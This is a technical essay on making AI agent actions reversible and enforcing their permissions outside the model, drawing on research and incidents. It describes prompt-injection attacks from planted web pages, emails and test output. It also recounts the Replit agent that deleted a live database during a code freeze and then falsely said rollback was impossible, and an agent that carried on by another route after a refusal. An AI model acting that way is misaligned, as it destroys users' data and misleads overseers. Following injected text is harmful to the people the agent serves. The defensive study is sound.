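Suppose the only flight and hotel room left are both non-refundable, and neither the airline nor the hotel offers a hold. If the runtime buys the flight first and the hotel then refuses the booking, the company has a useless ticket. Booking the room first risks a useless room. Sending both requests at once doesn't help, because either seller can still refuse after the other has accepted. Checking availability beforehand doesn't help either, because another customer can take the last room between the check and the purchase.

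Software on the buyer's side cannot close this gap unless at least one seller has promised in advance to complete its sale on request. Without that promise, one purchase always becomes final while the other can still fail. Try-confirm-cancel and two-phase commit both include such a promise, but most web services and mail servers don't offer one. Atomix therefore releases irreversible actions one at a time. If one keeps failing after another has gone out, Atomix stops and records which succeeded and which failed.

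Choosing the right order for the purchases can still reduce the expected loss. If the hotel refuses 5% of requests and the airline 1%, buying the €420 flight first loses an average of €21 per trip, while buying the €380 hotel first loses €3.80. The purchase most likely to fail should generally go first, and the email should go last because the runtime can keep retrying it.

### Checks before commit

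The rules so far establish only that earlier work has finished, and a completed trip booking can still be for the wrong city. Atomix supports a *pre-commit hook*, code that inspects the sealed transaction and can reject it. In a small test with 22 invalid transactions, Atomix committed all 22 without a hook and none with one.

For the business trip, the hook can be a short list of exact conditions. The log must show three confirmed bookings, their total must not exceed €1,000, the hotel nights must match the flight dates, and the email must go to the traveller. Ordinary code can check all of these without calling a model.

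Some conditions are harder to write down, such as whether a result answers the user's question. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) propose a definition of commit that includes such conditions. Under *semantic atomicity*, a task's effects become visible only after the required operations and checks succeed. Under *semantic consistency*, the outcome must satisfy the task's objectives and constraints and fit the available evidence, even if the agent reasons differently each time.

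Their system for data analysis applies this to small units of work. The agent explores the data, writes and runs code, and then has the result checked for execution errors, for problems that a language model notices, and for weak support in the evidence. To measure support, a small model computes its confidence in a piece of text of *n* tokens as

confidence = exp((1/*n*) Σ log *pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the probability it assigns to token *i*. The system compares its confidence in parts of the agent's code with and without the evidence from the exploration. If the evidence makes too little difference (less than 0.50 for every part), the code probably doesn't rest on that evidence, and the agent tries again. It gets two retries per unit, and failed attempts don't enter its memory or workspace.

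On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the system scored 74.6% with the model Qwen3.5, compared with 64.0% for the coding agent Claude Code using the same model. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%, and the cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61. Discarding failed attempts helped. In one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when the agent kept them. Sun and colleagues did not test the system with only the confidence check removed, so the check's contribution is unknown.

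None of these tasks involved payments or emails, and a failed analysis wastes only computing time. The confidence check also looks like a poor defence against prompt injection. If a hotel's page contains an instruction to book the most expensive suite, that text becomes part of the evidence and would presumably raise the model's confidence in booking it. A company could use the check to catch careless work, but it should keep the exact conditions as the final test.

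### What an approver needs to see

A person can judge things that rules and models handle poorly, but only with the right information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

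Hossain and colleagues propose that an approval screen show the user's original instruction word for word, the exact action about to run, its combined effect in one sentence, and links to the recorded events behind that sentence. The information comes from a monitor that tracks which sources the agent used to build each file, not from the agent's own account.

They tested this with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

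| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Combined effect, with links | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens contain the same facts, and the 7.9-point difference between them after statistical adjustment could be chance (the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). The summary is still useful because it is faster to read. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with both screens, so a single sentence may be too short for those cases.

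The same monitor did well when it blocked suspicious actions without human review. Across two small models, it cut completed unsafe actions from 110 to 13 in 240 attack runs, and completed harmless tasks fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. It makes sense to block recognizably unsafe actions automatically and send people only the uncertain cases.

An approval must also apply only to the action the person saw. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) is a good model for this. When a payer has to authenticate a remote payment, the bank must show the amount and the payee, and the resulting code works only for that amount and payee. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the named payees, so one approval could cover a total of €950 to the airline, hotel and rental firm.

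An agent's runtime should check that more than the amount and payee are unchanged, because a booking at the right hotel for the right price can still have the wrong dates. It can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes with the content, of all the arguments and any attachments. It then computes the hash again just before execution and refuses the call if the two differ.

### Approval fatigue

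People who see too many approval requests stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, such as a command without its effect on the files.

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

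Anthropic was promoting the classifier, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Even so, 13.6% is too low for ordinary prompts to be the main safeguard. Anthropic's usage data fits this conclusion, since users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Most prompts are probably harmless, which explains part of the difference, but a plan also gives users more useful information to review.

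Letting users write their own rules may not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents working under such rules took 148 actions that went beyond the task, 133 of which users had approved when prompted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure. A runtime that learns from past approvals which prompts to skip could therefore learn from approvals that users gave without reading the prompts.

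### Which actions to hold for a person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a runtime that first blocks forbidden requests, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. Risk depends on whether the action can be reversed and how much damage a mistake would do.

A rough calculation can help decide which actions to hold for review. Suppose one flight booking in 20 is wrong and cancelling costs €60, so mistakes cost an average of €3 per booking. If reviewers catch about 14% of the mistakes, as in Anthropic's experiment, each review saves about €0.41. Half a minute of an employee's time at €40 an hour costs €0.33, so the review barely pays for itself. For €20,000 transfers to new recipients, an error rate of one in a thousand costs an average of €20 per transfer. A review that catches the same share of mistakes would save about €2.72,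 and a more careful one would save much more.

Holding an action until the task settles is far less of a burden than asking a person to approve it, so the runtime can hold every email and transfer. For a routine confirmation to the traveller, the hold is enough. An email with an attachment to an outsider or a payment to an unfamiliar recipient also needs a person's approval. The runtime can similarly delay deletions to give someone time to cancel them.

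Timing matters for reversible work too, because a mistake found late can spoil every step after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks to minimize the total time spent confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing steps. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The model assumes that someone can redo a wrong step, so it doesn't help decide when to approve an irreversible one.

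The best time for the employee to approve the business trip is after the agent has found all three offers and before it buys anything. The employee sees one plan with the dates, the three sellers, the €950 total and the cancellation terms, and rejecting it costs nothing. The runtime requests approval again only if one of those details changes. If the sellers offer holds, the runtime can place them first so that the prices don't change while the employee decides. If the employee doesn't answer before the holds expire, the runtime should let them lapse.

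A refusal has to block every call that would have the same effect, as well as the one refused. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. If the employee rejects the hotel, the runtime should pause all hotel bookings until the employee gives new instructions. Otherwise the agent could reserve the same room through a different site.

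## Keeping data restorable

A deletion is easier to hold back than an email, because the system can hide the data from users immediately but keep it on disk until a deadline passes. If someone objects before then, the system can make the data visible again. Delaying deletion does not help when an agent overwrites a record with a wrong value. Recovery then requires an older copy, and the loss depends on how old the copy is and what has happened since.

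### Soft and delayed deletion

*Soft deletion* marks data as deleted without destroying it, and *delayed deletion* sets a time at which the system destroys it for good. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how the 48-hour delay at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, works for a storage volume:

1. The server checks that the user may access the environment. For a destructive change, the user must also be an administrator and pass two-factor authentication if it is switched on.
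2. A workflow on the durable execution engine Temporal writes a deletion time 48 hours ahead into the volume's record and emails the administrators.
3. The workflow waits, through any server restarts, for a signal or for the 48 hours to run out.
4. If someone cancels, the workflow clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
5. Otherwise, a second workflow detaches the volume from running services and destroys the data on disk.

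The simplified code that Abdelwahab published has two weak points. If a request doesn't ask for a delay, or lacks a user or a reference to the staged change, the code deletes the volume immediately. Refusing or delaying incomplete requests would be safer. A signal can also trigger the deletion before the delay ends, so an agent's token should not let the agent send one.

A deletion delay protects data only when the agent uses an interface that applies the delay. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a database volume. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because it had gone through the API. Anyone relying on a delay should therefore test it through every interface the agent could use.

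Backups need their own delay before deletion. Deleting a database cluster on ScyllaDB Cloud used to delete its nightly backups too. ScyllaDB now keeps the backups for one day by default, and customers can extend the retention period to 60 days or turn retention off.

### Snapshots and point-in-time recovery

A *snapshot* preserves the state of a disk or database at one moment. Most are *copy-on-write*, meaning the snapshot and the live data share each block until it changes, and the system then stores a second version. Snapshots are therefore quick to make and take up little space at first.

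Railway's *Backups* offers daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies kept for 27 days and monthly copies kept for 89 days. To restore one, Railway creates a new volume from the snapshot and replaces the old volume with it once the user approves. The old volume is disconnected but stays in the project. This is a good design because the old volume still holds everything written since the snapshot, some of which the company may need.

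A snapshot can recover both overwritten and deleted data, but it contains nothing written after it was made. If snapshots are daily, restoring one can lose almost a day of valid work.

*Point-in-time recovery* narrows that gap by combining a full copy with the database's write-ahead log. The database loads the copy and replays the log up to a chosen moment, such as one second before the mistake. Crunchy Data's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, its edition of a chapter from the PostgreSQL manual, notes that this method can only restore everything on the database server. Undoing one wrong row this way therefore also returns every other table to its state at the chosen moment.

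### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform where users create software by describing it. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

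The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and SaaStr found no way to enforce it on Replit. SaaStr hadn't realized that the app used a single database for both development and live use. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on that database.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. SaaStr calls the statement a lie, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. It seems at least as likely that the agent guessed wrong as that it tried to conceal something. Either way, after a loss, someone should check the provider's recovery tools before accepting an agent's account of them.

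Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is the most important of these because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Replit now blocks the agent from changing the production database and lets it read production data only from a read-only copy.

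Production data is still at some risk. When the user publishes the app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the production database. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but if a column was only renamed and the user doesn't confirm this, the column's data is lost. Bugs in the agent's code can also write wrong values to production data once the app is published.

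Replit's documentation gives these recovery windows:

| Problem | Recovery | Window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent damages the development database | Return to a checkpoint, which also restores the files and the agent's memory | Any checkpoint the agent created |
| Production data is wrong or missing | Point-in-time recovery, to any second | 7 days by default; users can choose 6 hours to 7 days, up to 28 days on higher plans, or none |
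| Production data is wrong or missing | Restore a daily backup, if the user has scheduled them | 7 days on the Core plan; up to 28 on higher plans |
| Someone removes the production database | Ask Replit's support staff to recover it | 7 days |

Point-in-time recovery on Replit only goes backwards. A user who restores production to Tuesday can't then return to Wednesday, so any newer records should be exported first. If the user restores from a daily backup instead, support staff can bring back the data it replaced. Restoring production data doesn't change the app's code, so the code may refer to columns that the older database doesn't have.

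### One bad write and 200 valid orders

Suppose the travel site that sold the company its business trip uses an agent to update hotel rates. At 10:00 the agent changes one hotel's rate from €100 to €10 a night. Someone notices at 11:00, after the site has taken 200 valid orders. Twelve of them, covering 36 nights, are for the mispriced hotel.

If the site restores its database to 09:59, the rate is €100 again, but all 200 orders disappear, even though the customers have paid and the airlines and hotels still have the bookings. The site then has to rebuild the orders from payment records and emails, much as PocketOS's customers did. Restoring a snapshot from midnight would be worse, because the site would also lose the orders from the ten hours before the mistake.

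*Selective repair* changes only what the bad write damaged:

1. The site stops the agent and pauses sales of the affected hotel.
2. It restores the 09:59 state into a separate copy and leaves the live database running. On Replit, it could use the read-only view of past data instead.
3. It compares the two versions, using the agent's log to find every row the agent changed.
4. It writes €100 back, but only if the live rate is still €10. If the hotel has since raised its rate to €110, restoring €100 would introduce a second error.
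5. It looks for later records that used the wrong rate.

After the fourth step, the rate is correct and all 200 orders are still there. The twelve orders for the mispriced hotel total €3,240 less than they should, and the other 188 need no further work. A query can find the twelve, but someone has to decide whether to honour the price, ask for more money or cancel. If only the stored totals were changed, the orders would no longer match the card payments.

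The wrong rate may also have affected other records, such as commissions and revenue reports. If the cheap nights filled the hotel, other customers may have seen it as sold out and booked elsewhere, and comparing the two databases would not reveal those lost bookings. The longer a bad write goes unnoticed, the more of these effects have to be traced.

Replaying the log without the bad write would still give the twelve orders their low totals, because a typical write-ahead log records the resulting data, not the calculation that produced it. If the site had instead saved the customers' original requests, it could rerun them at €100, but the customers never agreed to pay that.

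Full restoration is better when the damage is widespread and little valid work has followed it, for example, when an agent empties every table and the app stops. It is also quicker and needs less judgement. The site should still keep a copy of the damaged database in case it contains something worth saving.

Selective repair is harder if nobody knows when the damage happened. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes a binary search for the transaction responsible. Starting from a known good state, the agent replays the first half of the log in a separate copy and tests the result. If the error appears, the cause is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. The agent then splits that half in the same way, and continues until one transaction is left. Searching 1,000 transactions takes about ten tests. The search can go wrong if a later transaction hides the error.

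### Working on a branch

The site could have avoided the repair if the agent had changed rates on a *branch*, a writable copy of the database that shares unchanged data with the original. An ordinary check could then have rejected a 90% price cut, and the site would have deleted the branch before any customer saw the rate.

To create a database branch, Neon marks a position in the write-ahead log and stores the branch's later changes separately. Dolt stores data in a tree similar to that of the version-control tool Git, so creating a branch only adds a pointer.

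Branches protect live data only if the agent can't bypass them, and a useful change eventually has to reach the live database. Customers keep placing orders while the agent works, so the site has to merge the new rates into the current data instead of replacing the live database with the branch. Dolt can compare and merge branches. Neon can do neither, so a site using it would have to apply the approved changes again on the live database. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a small database that runs in a browser, also lets an agent *rebase* a branch, which moves its starting point to the latest live data.

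*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. In the tests by Ang and colleagues, no system completed all five simulated workloads within two hours. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Neon's reads stayed fast, but Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one.

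These results are discouraging for an agent that explores hundreds of alternatives at once, but much less so for a travel site that needs one branch per task. No other users were changing the data during the tests, so the results don't show how well any system merges a branch into a busy database.

Branching only the database may also not be enough. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a Python program that holds the database's structure in memory and may keep using the old structure after the agent switches branches. The paper's prototype therefore saves files and memory as well. In early tests, it saved 1 GB of these in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing container tool. No such tool can branch an airline's system, so bookings there still need compensating actions.

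### Staged file changes

Files can have a similar safeguard. A team led from Brown University built ef, a command that runs a program against a private view of the computer's files and asks the user which changes to keep (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*). Ef uses Linux's OverlayFS, which presents two layers of files as one. The lower layer is the real file system, and the upper layer is a temporary directory.

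When the program reads a file, it gets the upper layer's version if there is one, and the real file otherwise. When it changes a file, the new version goes into the upper layer. When it deletes a file, it leaves a marker there that hides the real one. At the end, ef lists the changes, and the user can apply all, some or none of them. A later program can also run on top of changes the user hasn't applied yet.

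One example is a clean-up command, written by a language model, that is meant to delete a single directory. If someone runs it from the wrong place, it deletes every file the user is allowed to change. With ef, the user sees a list of family photos the command would delete and can reject the deletion.

Lamprou and colleagues tested ef on 23 programs. ef captured the relevant changes every time, and applying them all left the same files as running the program normally. Five scripts written by ChatGPT took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long with ef as without it. The largest slowdown was 8.3 times, for a job that ran a short command many times, with each run traced. Every program ran faster with ef than in a Docker container, a common way to isolate software.

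This is a good safeguard against accidents, but Lamprou and colleagues did not design it to stop malicious programs that try to get around it. Staging file changes also doesn't stop a program from reading a secret and sending it elsewhere, so the user has to hide sensitive files or switch off network access.

If someone edits the real file while the staged version awaits review, ef appears to overwrite that edit with the older staged work when the user applies the changes. Applying only some of the changes can leave a program with new code and an old configuration file, so the user should test the combination before relying on it.

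### Undoing repairs that make things worse

An agent that repairs cloud servers often can't know in advance whether a change will help. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system that tries a repair, measures the result and reverses the repair if the servers are worse off. It scores the severity of a problem as

*μ* = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × service-agreement violations + *w*₃ × lost capacity

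where the weights *w* are positive and a complete crash counts as infinite. Each repair then goes through three steps:

1. STRATUS records the current state and stops its other agents from making changes.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, putting each change and the earlier state on a stack.
3. It measures severity again. If the score is no higher than before, the repair stays. Otherwise, an undo agent works back through the stack, starting with the latest change.

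In one example, an upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. A faulty software image raises the score from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS restores the original state.

Every command needs a way to undo it. STRATUS rejects destructive commands that can't be undone, or replaces them with recoverable ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

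Chen and colleagues prove that severity after a repair or reversal is never higher than it was at the start, provided the undo is exact and no other agent makes changes at the same time. The guarantee is limited because the proof treats the state with a score of 30 as hidden, even though customers still use the servers during it. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when applications have their own data or deal with outside services.

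STRATUS was tested on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a collection of simulated cloud failures. All the agents below used GPT-4o, now an old model.

| Agent | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 9 of 13 | 13.5 minutes | $0.88 |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 2 of 13 | 1.2 minutes | $0.16 |
| STRATUS, retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 20.4 minutes | $0.93 |
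| Best other agent | 6 of 13 | 3.7 minutes | $0.21 |

The most useful result is the comparison of retries with and without undo. Retrying from the state that a failed repair left behind solved only one more problem than giving up after the first attempt, while restoring the original state before each retry solved seven more than giving up. This is a large difference, though the sample is small.

On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. This result deserves less weight because STRATUS solved eight of the problems by restarting faulty components. That worked only because the simulated fault did not return after a restart, whereas a real configuration error would have.

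*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, recommends safety rules that allow agents' actions to be rolled back, and cites STRATUS as support. This is reasonable for server configuration, where alerts quickly show whether a repair has failed, but it works less well for business data. A hotel rate mistakenly set to €10 causes no alert and uses no extra capacity, so a health score based on alerts and capacity would not trigger a rollback.

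### What an auditor should check

An auditor should first find out whether the agent's credentials can destroy the backups as well as the data. That includes any credentials the agent could find on the same machine, as the PocketOS agent did. Wiping a Railway volume also deletes its backups, so they don't protect against a token that can wipe the volume. Users can restore these backups only into the same project and environment. Recovery also depends on settings, because Replit's users can turn off point-in-time recovery.

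The safest copy is in a separate account, ideally with another provider, that the agent's credentials cannot access. Using another provider also helps if the first one makes a mistake. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* describes how Google Cloud deleted systems belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. UniSuper had kept backups elsewhere, but its members still could not see their balances for a few weeks.

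The auditor should also ask for evidence that someone has restored a backup, since a successful backup job doesn't prove that anyone can use the backup. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends testing that the data can be restored and that every service that depends on it works again. For the travel site, someone could restore yesterday's database into a separate environment, compare the number and total value of orders with the payment records, and then place a test order. They should record how long this takes. The tests should include a backup from before the database's structure last changed, because the current app may not work with it.

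Finally, the company has to keep backups for longer than it takes to notice damage. If an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on Friday and nobody looks until Monday morning, a 48-hour recovery window will have ended on Sunday evening. Wrong values usually take longer to find than missing data. If the company checks its ledger against bank statements once a month, even a 28-day window can end before anyone sees the error. It would need at least 31 days, plus time to investigate and restore the data.

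## Deciding what the agent may do and enforcing it outside the model

A backup in a separate account survives an agent's mistakes because the agent has no authority there. Limiting the agent's authority works for tools too, and it matters most for actions that no backup or refund can repair. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the standard form of the least-privilege rule in 1975, which is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They also called for complete mediation, which requires a check on every access, not just the first.

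Agents often use more authority than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. The frameworks that developers build agents with do little to prevent this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several common ones and found that they control which tools an agent has but don't authorize individual calls by default, so an agent with a payment tool can pay anyone.

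### Access lists and capabilities

A resource's *access list* records who may use it. The server identifies the sender of each request and checks the list for its name. A capability itself grants the authority to act, so the server checks what the capability permits instead of who sent the request.

Suppose a hotel-booking service has a company's AI travel agent on its access list, and a planted instruction makes the agent request the most expensive suite. The service books the suite because the agent is on the list. If the service instead required a capability for each booking, and the agent held one only for a single standard room at up to €380, the service would reject the request. An access list does make it easier for an auditor to find everyone who can change a particular database, while capabilities make it easier to find everything a particular agent can change.

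Many agent systems keep the capabilities in a table outside the model. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes one called CapScope. The model still names a file or command in ordinary text, and the runtime checks that name against the permissions it holds for that agent. The model can't alter the table or leak a token it has never seen.

### A policy for the business trip

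The company can work out what the agent may do in five steps:

1. List the tools the task needs and remove the rest.
2. Restrict their arguments, such as the recipient, the amount and the dates.
3. Set an expiry time and a maximum number of calls.
4. Fix these limits before the agent reads any text that an outsider could have written.
5. Put the check in an *enforcement point*, ordinary code that examines every call before it runs.

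*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends limiting the data that tools return. For example, the runtime can remove a passport number from the traveller's profile before the model reads it. For the last step, AWS lists relying on the agent's own judgment without an independent check as a common mistake.

The enforcement point has to check the call at the moment it takes effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading order that waits in a queue after approval. If the agent's trading limit falls in the meantime, a program that treats the order as approved will exceed the new limit. The travel company's outbox has the same weakness, so the relay should check again before it sends the confirmation email.

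The fourth step is difficult for a trip because nobody knows which hotel the agent will propose until it has searched the web. The company can solve this by letting the employee's request set upper limits before the search, then having the runtime narrow the permissions once the employee has approved a plan. A malicious hotel page may influence which room the agent proposes, but it can't raise those limits, and no booking can run until the employee approves.

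| Tool | Ceiling, from the request | After approval | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights, hotels and cars | The trip's cities and dates | Nothing | 50 |
| Book a flight | This traveller, 10 and 12 June, up to €500 | The approved fare, €420 | 1 |
| Book a hotel | The destination, 10–12 June, up to €450 | The approved room, €380 | 1 |
| Rent a car | The destination, 10–12 June, up to €200 | The approved car, €150 | 1 |
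| Write to the ledger | Add an entry for this trip | An entry that matches the log | 1 |
| Send an email | To the traveller, from the template | The same | 1 |

The booking permissions expire 30 minutes after approval, and the enforcement point refuses anything not in the table. A retry with the same idempotency key doesn't count as a second call. Cancellations aren't in the table because the runtime's recovery code handles them, and it may have to do so after the agent's permissions have expired. The three purchase ceilings add up to €1,150, so the company also needs a limit on total spending.

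### Policies written by developers

In Suresh and Gao's *AGENTCAP* (2026), developers write a policy for each kind of application. A sample rule for a bank lets the agent make one payment within 30 seconds, for a listed purpose, after it has checked the balance. The model supplies the purpose, so an attacker can influence that purpose. The rule about the recipient gives better protection because the runtime records where each value came from and refuses the payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text. The agent can then pay a supplier the user named, but not an account that appears only in a planted transaction note.

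Suresh and Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. Attack success fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with the newer GPT-5.4. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run, and none of the attacks adapted to the defence. Some attacks still worked on GPT-4o, both here and on a second benchmark. They used arguments the policy didn't protect or data fields it hadn't labelled as untrusted, or aimed only to change the agent's written answer.

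AGENTCAP gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after a refused call. The sample payment rule requires a score of at least 0.8, so a single refusal would block payments. At the default recovery rate, the agent would need 79 normal outcomes before it could pay again. An attacker could stop the company's bookings by getting the agent to make one forbidden request, and an overly strict rule could do the same by accident.

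### Policies generated from the request

Developers can't write a separate policy for every request a general-purpose assistant might receive. Conseca, the system presented in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), has a language model write a policy for each request. The model gets the user's request and information the developer trusts, such as file names and email addresses, but not the contents of emails. It writes a rule for each tool, with a reason that a person can review, and ordinary code enforces the rules.

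On 20 file and email tasks, an agent using Gemini 1.5 Pro completed an average of 14.0 without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a fixed policy that blocked all changes. The security test was much smaller, using one planted email with instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the instructions in urgent emails.

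Conseca's rules use regular expressions, text-matching patterns that are easy to get wrong. A sample rule meant to limit recipients to work.com appears to search for that name anywhere in the address, so it would also accept addresses at work.com.attacker.net. Comparing the recipient with a list of exact addresses is safer.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change as the agent learns more. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

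*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

so that it allows nothing the old policy didn't. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, tests this without consulting a language model. Any other change needs approval. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The agent needs approval to add the Slack messaging tool, but the policy can then limit messages to the user's own Slack account automatically. If another email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, the agent would need a new email permission, which again requires approval.

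With GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test automatically approved every policy expansion. The initial policy alone cut the rate to 2.5%, and human review brought it to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the burden on reviewers is low. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool's result can lead the model to propose looser rules. The safeguard then depends on a person reading the prompt, which approval fatigue makes unreliable.

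Suresh and Gao reran Progent on a larger version of AgentDojo. Progent allowed about as many attacks as AGENTCAP, but when there were no attacks it completed 68.0% of the tasks, compared with AGENTCAP's 78.4%. Progent's generated rules often limited arguments to values the model had anticipated, which blocked legitimate calls. A competitor ran this test, but the explanation is plausible.

### Different permissions for different agents

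CapScope also generates its policy with a model, but it sets the maximum permissions for the task before any agent opens a file, then gives each agent only some of them. In a software repair, the agent that runs the tests can't edit the source code, and the agent that edits the code gets only the write access it needs. Suppose an attacker plants text in the test output telling the agent to replace a signing key in a source file. A single policy for the whole task would allow the replacement because the repair requires source edits. CapScope blocks it because the agent that read the output has no write permission.

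Bouras and colleagues tested five repair tasks with the model qwen3.5-flash. The planted action took effect in 47 of 75 runs without restrictions, in 46 with a fixed list of forbidden actions, in 33 with one policy written for the task, and in 3 with CapScope. The three planted actions that succeeded under CapScope came through an instruction file that the coordinating agent normally reads, presumably because that agent also helps decide which permissions the others receive. Average running time rose from 145 to 316 seconds, partly because agents kept retrying refused calls.

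The travel company could divide the work in a similar way. One agent reads web pages and can only search. It passes offer numbers, dates and prices to a second agent, which can book but never reads a web page. If ordinary code checks the format of those fields, an attacker has little room to plant instructions for the second agent.

The table compares results without and with each system. The AGENTCAP task figures come from runs under attack. The tests differ too much to rank the systems by these results.

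| System | Benchmark | Model | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | 20 file and email tasks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | No rate measured | 14.0 → 12.0 of 20 |
| Progent | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent | ASB, ten simulated kinds of agent | GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | Little change |
| CapScope | Five software repairs | qwen3.5-flash | 47 → 3 of 75 | 72 → 68 of 75 |
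| AGENTCAP | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AGENTCAP | AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| AGENTCAP | InjecAgent, simulated tool calls | GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| AGENTCAP | InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

### Permissions derived from the tools

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid using a model to choose permissions. They start from OAuth, the standard that lets an app use someone's account without learning the password. A service such as Gmail defines *scopes*, each covering a set of operations, and publishes which scopes permit which operation. When an agent submits its plan, MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call:

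minimize Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

where *x*ᵥ is 1 if the set includes scope *v* and 0 otherwise, and the cost is based on how many operations the scope permits. The user then approves any scopes the agent doesn't already have, either once, for the session or permanently.

Choosing scopes is hard. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one route, and scope names can mislead. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose, three commercial models found the best answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20% to 34%. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models both left out permissions the task needed and granted ones it didn't, so making a model more cautious won't fix both errors.

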